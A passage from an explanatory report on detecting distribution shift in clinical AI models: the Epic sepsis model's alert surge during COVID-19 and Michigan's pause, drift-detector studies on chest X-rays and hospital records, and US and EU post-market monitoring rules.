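The new version beat the old one at every site, but a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so a threshold of 37 would catch fewer there.

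The measured AUROC also depends on what the evaluators count. At Michigan it was 0.82 when they counted each visit once, and 0.72 when they counted every score and checked whether sepsis followed at any time during the stay. A team that switched from the first measure to the second would see a large drop in AUROC without any distribution shift.

Alerts may also have influenced the labels. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. The researchers point out that recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new version replaced the old one. But the old version had also been sending alerts, so this suggests only that the new alerts had no more influence than the old ones.

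In August 2025, four years after the Michigan evaluation, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### Switching off the alerts in April 2020

The first version was also involved in a widely cited case of distribution shift. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report that the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated the model in April 2020 because the pandemic had caused spurious alerts. They say the shift had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee, whose chair co-wrote the letter, made the decision.

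Nurses at one hospital were the first to notice the problem and complained of too many sepsis alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The researchers then counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, aligning the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

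| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before the first case | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left fewer low-risk patients on the wards. Three weeks before the first case there were 953 alerts a day. If only patients without alerts had gone, the share would have risen to 14% (953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients). But it reached 21%, so the remaining patients were also setting off more alerts.

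Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether those extra alerts were wrong. Many COVID-19 patients were critically ill, and alerts about patients who were deteriorating may have been correct. It is plausible but untested that the model was mistaking COVID-19 for bacterial sepsis. The pause was still reasonable, because hospitals had designed their response to these alerts for bacterial sepsis and staff had little time to spare.

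A chart of alerts per patient might have revealed the change slightly before the nurses' complaints led to action. The rate had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks, so 15% in the third week stood out. The total number of alerts was a worse signal at that point, because the fall in patient numbers partly hid the increase. But these figures are averages, and the smaller hospitals varied more.

The hospital could act quickly because it had a committee with the power to stop the alerts. Michigan later resumed using the first version of the model for live alerts, then changed to the second in November 2024, as Wong, Currey and colleagues report.

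### Google Flu Trends and changes in record-keeping

Google Flu Trends, a public website, estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson and colleagues, summarises an account of its failure that Lazer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2014. The model relied too heavily on seasonal patterns. It completely missed the H1N1 flu pandemic that began in spring 2009, and its estimates became steadily worse and eventually far too high.

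A search term that merely peaks in winter tracks flu well until an outbreak comes in another season. American health authorities publish regular counts of doctor visits for flu-like illness, which arrive later than search data but soon enough to correct a model. Missing labels therefore do not explain why the errors in Google Flu Trends lasted. Lazer and colleagues criticised the product for making too little use of such public data.

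In other cases, people changed how they recorded data. One research model predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance dropped suddenly when the hospital switched to data-management software that stored identical measurements slightly differently. Researchers traced the fault and changed the model's inputs so that it worked with both the old and new software. That would have been the wrong remedy if the patient population had changed.

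Changes to diagnostic and billing codes can affect many models at once. When American insurers moved to a new edition of the standard diagnostic codes, one in six diagnostic categories was immediately recorded at least 20% more or less often. New payment rules for sepsis led to a 2.8-fold increase in recorded severe sepsis almost immediately, and the recorded death rate among these patients fell. A monitor that tracked diagnoses should have raised an alarm in both cases, but staff would have been mistaken to take it as a sign of an epidemic.

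The supplement also lists models whose performance depended on where or how people used them:

| Model | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract diagnosis | Several Chinese hospitals instead of a pilot study | Accuracy fell from over 98% to under 89% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis outcomes | A public safety-net hospital instead of a university one | AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.74 |
| Melanoma detection | Surgical ink marks on the skin | Specificity differed by up to 40% |

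Researchers discovered all three differences by running a study or trial, and not through routine monitoring.

### Detectors on chest X-rays when COVID-19 appeared

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested shift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group near Toronto. A neural network classified each image for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers used MMD to compare samples of images based on an autoencoder's 512-number summary of each image, the network's 14 outputs, or both together.

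The pandemic test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The combined detector signalled a change after COVID-19 arrived and another when the first wave ended, both times with a delay. The network's average AUROC barely changed.

Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect shift, but a hospital may not need to detect a shift that leaves performance unchanged. Still, the stable AUROC does not prove that this shift was harmless. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not show whether the network missed signs specific to it. Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and a new disease can affect its accuracy too. The detector may also have reacted to the absence of other patients, because many people stayed away from hospital during the lockdown.

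In further experiments, the researchers replaced part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from a single group of patients. The combined detector detected the change when they replaced 5% of the sample with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when the images came from patients over 65. The groups' starting shares explain part of this difference. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so the first replacement nearly doubled their share, to 11%. Patients over 65 made up 62%, and the second replacement raised their share to 73%. But starting shares cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector was better at detecting extra inpatients than extra outpatients, even though inpatients were more common.

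Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, the detector caught the shift when 40% of the sample had been replaced with images of men, but with 500 it missed even the largest change. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

The study also gives a good reason to track inputs even when a hospital regularly checks accuracy. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and auditors label 90 men and 10 women each month to match the hospital's patients. They measure about 91% accuracy. If the patients become 90% women and the auditors keep the old sample, they still measure 91%, although the true figure is now 81%. An alarm on the inputs would alert them to the change in patients, so they could adjust the sample.

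### Detectors on records from seven hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Their neural network predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They first compared detectors on artificial changes, such as added noise and swapped features, and chose MMD on the network's outputs. They then applied it to known differences and events.

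| Change | Did the detector signal? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more strongly the younger they were |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Fewer BNP and D-dimer blood tests at one hospital | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
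| Men or women only | No |
| Pandemic period as a whole | No |
| Two-week windows in April 2020 | Yes |

The two pandemic results illustrate how a long window can dilute a short disturbance. The result for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, is harder to interpret. Finlayson and colleagues give the same change of test as an example of a shift that can require updating a model. The network may have relied so little on troponin that the change was harmless, or the detector may have missed a harmful change.

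The drop in BNP and D-dimer tests coincided with worse predictions for some patients. For people with respiratory disease, the AUROC fell by 0.12. The paper gives 2015 as the date for one test and 2018 for the other, then swaps them in the next sentence, so it is a weak source on how quickly the detector responded.

Subasri and colleagues also simulated retraining the network on the previous 60 days of data whenever the detector signalled a shift. They report that this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and that during the pandemic it raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the network unchanged. That figure is probably an error. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the original network could have scored at most 0.56, but elsewhere in the paper it scores between 0.75 and 0.87 for most groups of patients. Retraining may still have helped, but by an unknown amount.

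Both studies make their detectors look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers knew what had happened and roughly when. The more detectors a researcher tries on a known event, the more likely it is that one will raise an alarm by chance. Subasri and colleagues reduced this problem by using artificial changes to choose their detector, but they still picked time windows that covered the known events. Kore and colleagues tested three detectors and did not correct their p-values for repeated tests. A hospital has to choose its detector and window before it knows what will change, then investigate every alarm, including those without an obvious cause such as a pandemic.

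The two studies are not fully independent evidence, because they share several authors and two hospitals.

### Why monitoring fails in practice

The most basic obstacle to monitoring is a lack of labels, and automation can make labels scarcer. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses systems that report an X-ray as normal without a radiologist seeing it. Hospitals normally find errors by comparing one reader's reports with another's, but here there is no second reader. The article suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the images, which takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If the system wrongly calls 1 in 500 images normal, a radiologist who rereads 1,000 of them will find two errors on average. If the error rate doubles, the average rises to four, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

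Hospitals also may not record the characteristic that changed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) gives the example of a test for diabetic eye disease that clinics come to use mainly where image quality is poor, and the records may not show this.

Too many alarms are a problem for both the people who use a model and those who monitor it. With the second version of the Epic model, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. A monitoring team gets more false alarms with every model and statistic it tests, and after a few months it may stop investigating alarms.

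Someone also has to be responsible for responding to alarms. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a governance committee that includes clinicians and technical staff, and an easy way for clinicians to report problems and learn what happened to their reports. They divide the work by who is likely to notice a problem. For instance, IT staff should flag software changes before they reach a model, while doctors should flag predictions that no longer match their own judgement. This approach suits changes that people can see, such as a new scanner or a pandemic, but it is less likely to catch a slow decline, because each doctor sees few of a model's errors and may get used to them.

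*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) asks what a hospital should do when different monitors disagree, as they did in the X-ray study. An alarm about the images alone might justify labelling a few hundred recent cases, while a measured fall in accuracy might justify switching the model off. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) recommends agreeing on "stop rules" in advance. Without them, staff have to decide under pressure whether a doubtful model is better than none.

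### How many hospitals monitor their models

The systematic review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those that monitored it had no continuous drift detection, and 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

These are percentages of hospitals, not models, so a hospital that checks only one of its ten tools may count as monitoring. That would fit the claim in *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. The same article says monitoring is rarely funded.

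Hospitals that want to improve their monitoring have little tested advice to follow. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 publications on the subject. A third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The review found only one guideline, which contained little advice on which measures or statistical methods to use.

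### What regulators require

Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that Britain, the European Union and the United States all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from the approval process to real-world use in 2026. In the United States, much of this is still under development. On 18 November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, announced a contract with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable or budget. ECRI's network for reporting problems with medical devices now also covers AI, and ECRI has begun to receive reports.

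Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. He doubted that requiring a clinician to look at an AI-read X-ray gives much protection, because a quick glance may miss important errors and hospitals often cannot tell how many it catches.

A manufacturer can make planned changes to a released model without a new FDA application if the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. They are voluntary and cover only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. A plan for yearly retraining on recent patients could help with a gradually ageing population, but would not necessarily allow a manufacturer to add a new disease during a pandemic.

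Since May 2021, the European Union's general rules for medical devices have required manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. Article 72 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. As of December 2026, this requirement does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies it to them from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

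*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes that manufacturers meet Article 72 by tracking changes in inputs and outputs, error rates by subgroup, and how often doctors override the system. It also recommends that contracts specify which of these tasks belong to the manufacturer and which to the hospital. This matters because the manufacturer usually understands the model better, but the hospital has the patients' outcomes.

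According to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a guide for healthcare facilities, hospitals themselves will have to appoint qualified people to oversee each high-risk system, with the authority and technical means to switch it off. This would legally require the kind of arrangement that allowed Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts.

*From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (2026) notes that neither the EU's AI Act nor its rules for medical devices specify measures of drift suited to models that write free text. It recommends that each hospital keep its own set of reference cases, run them through the model on a fixed schedule, and decide beforehand what to do if the results change.
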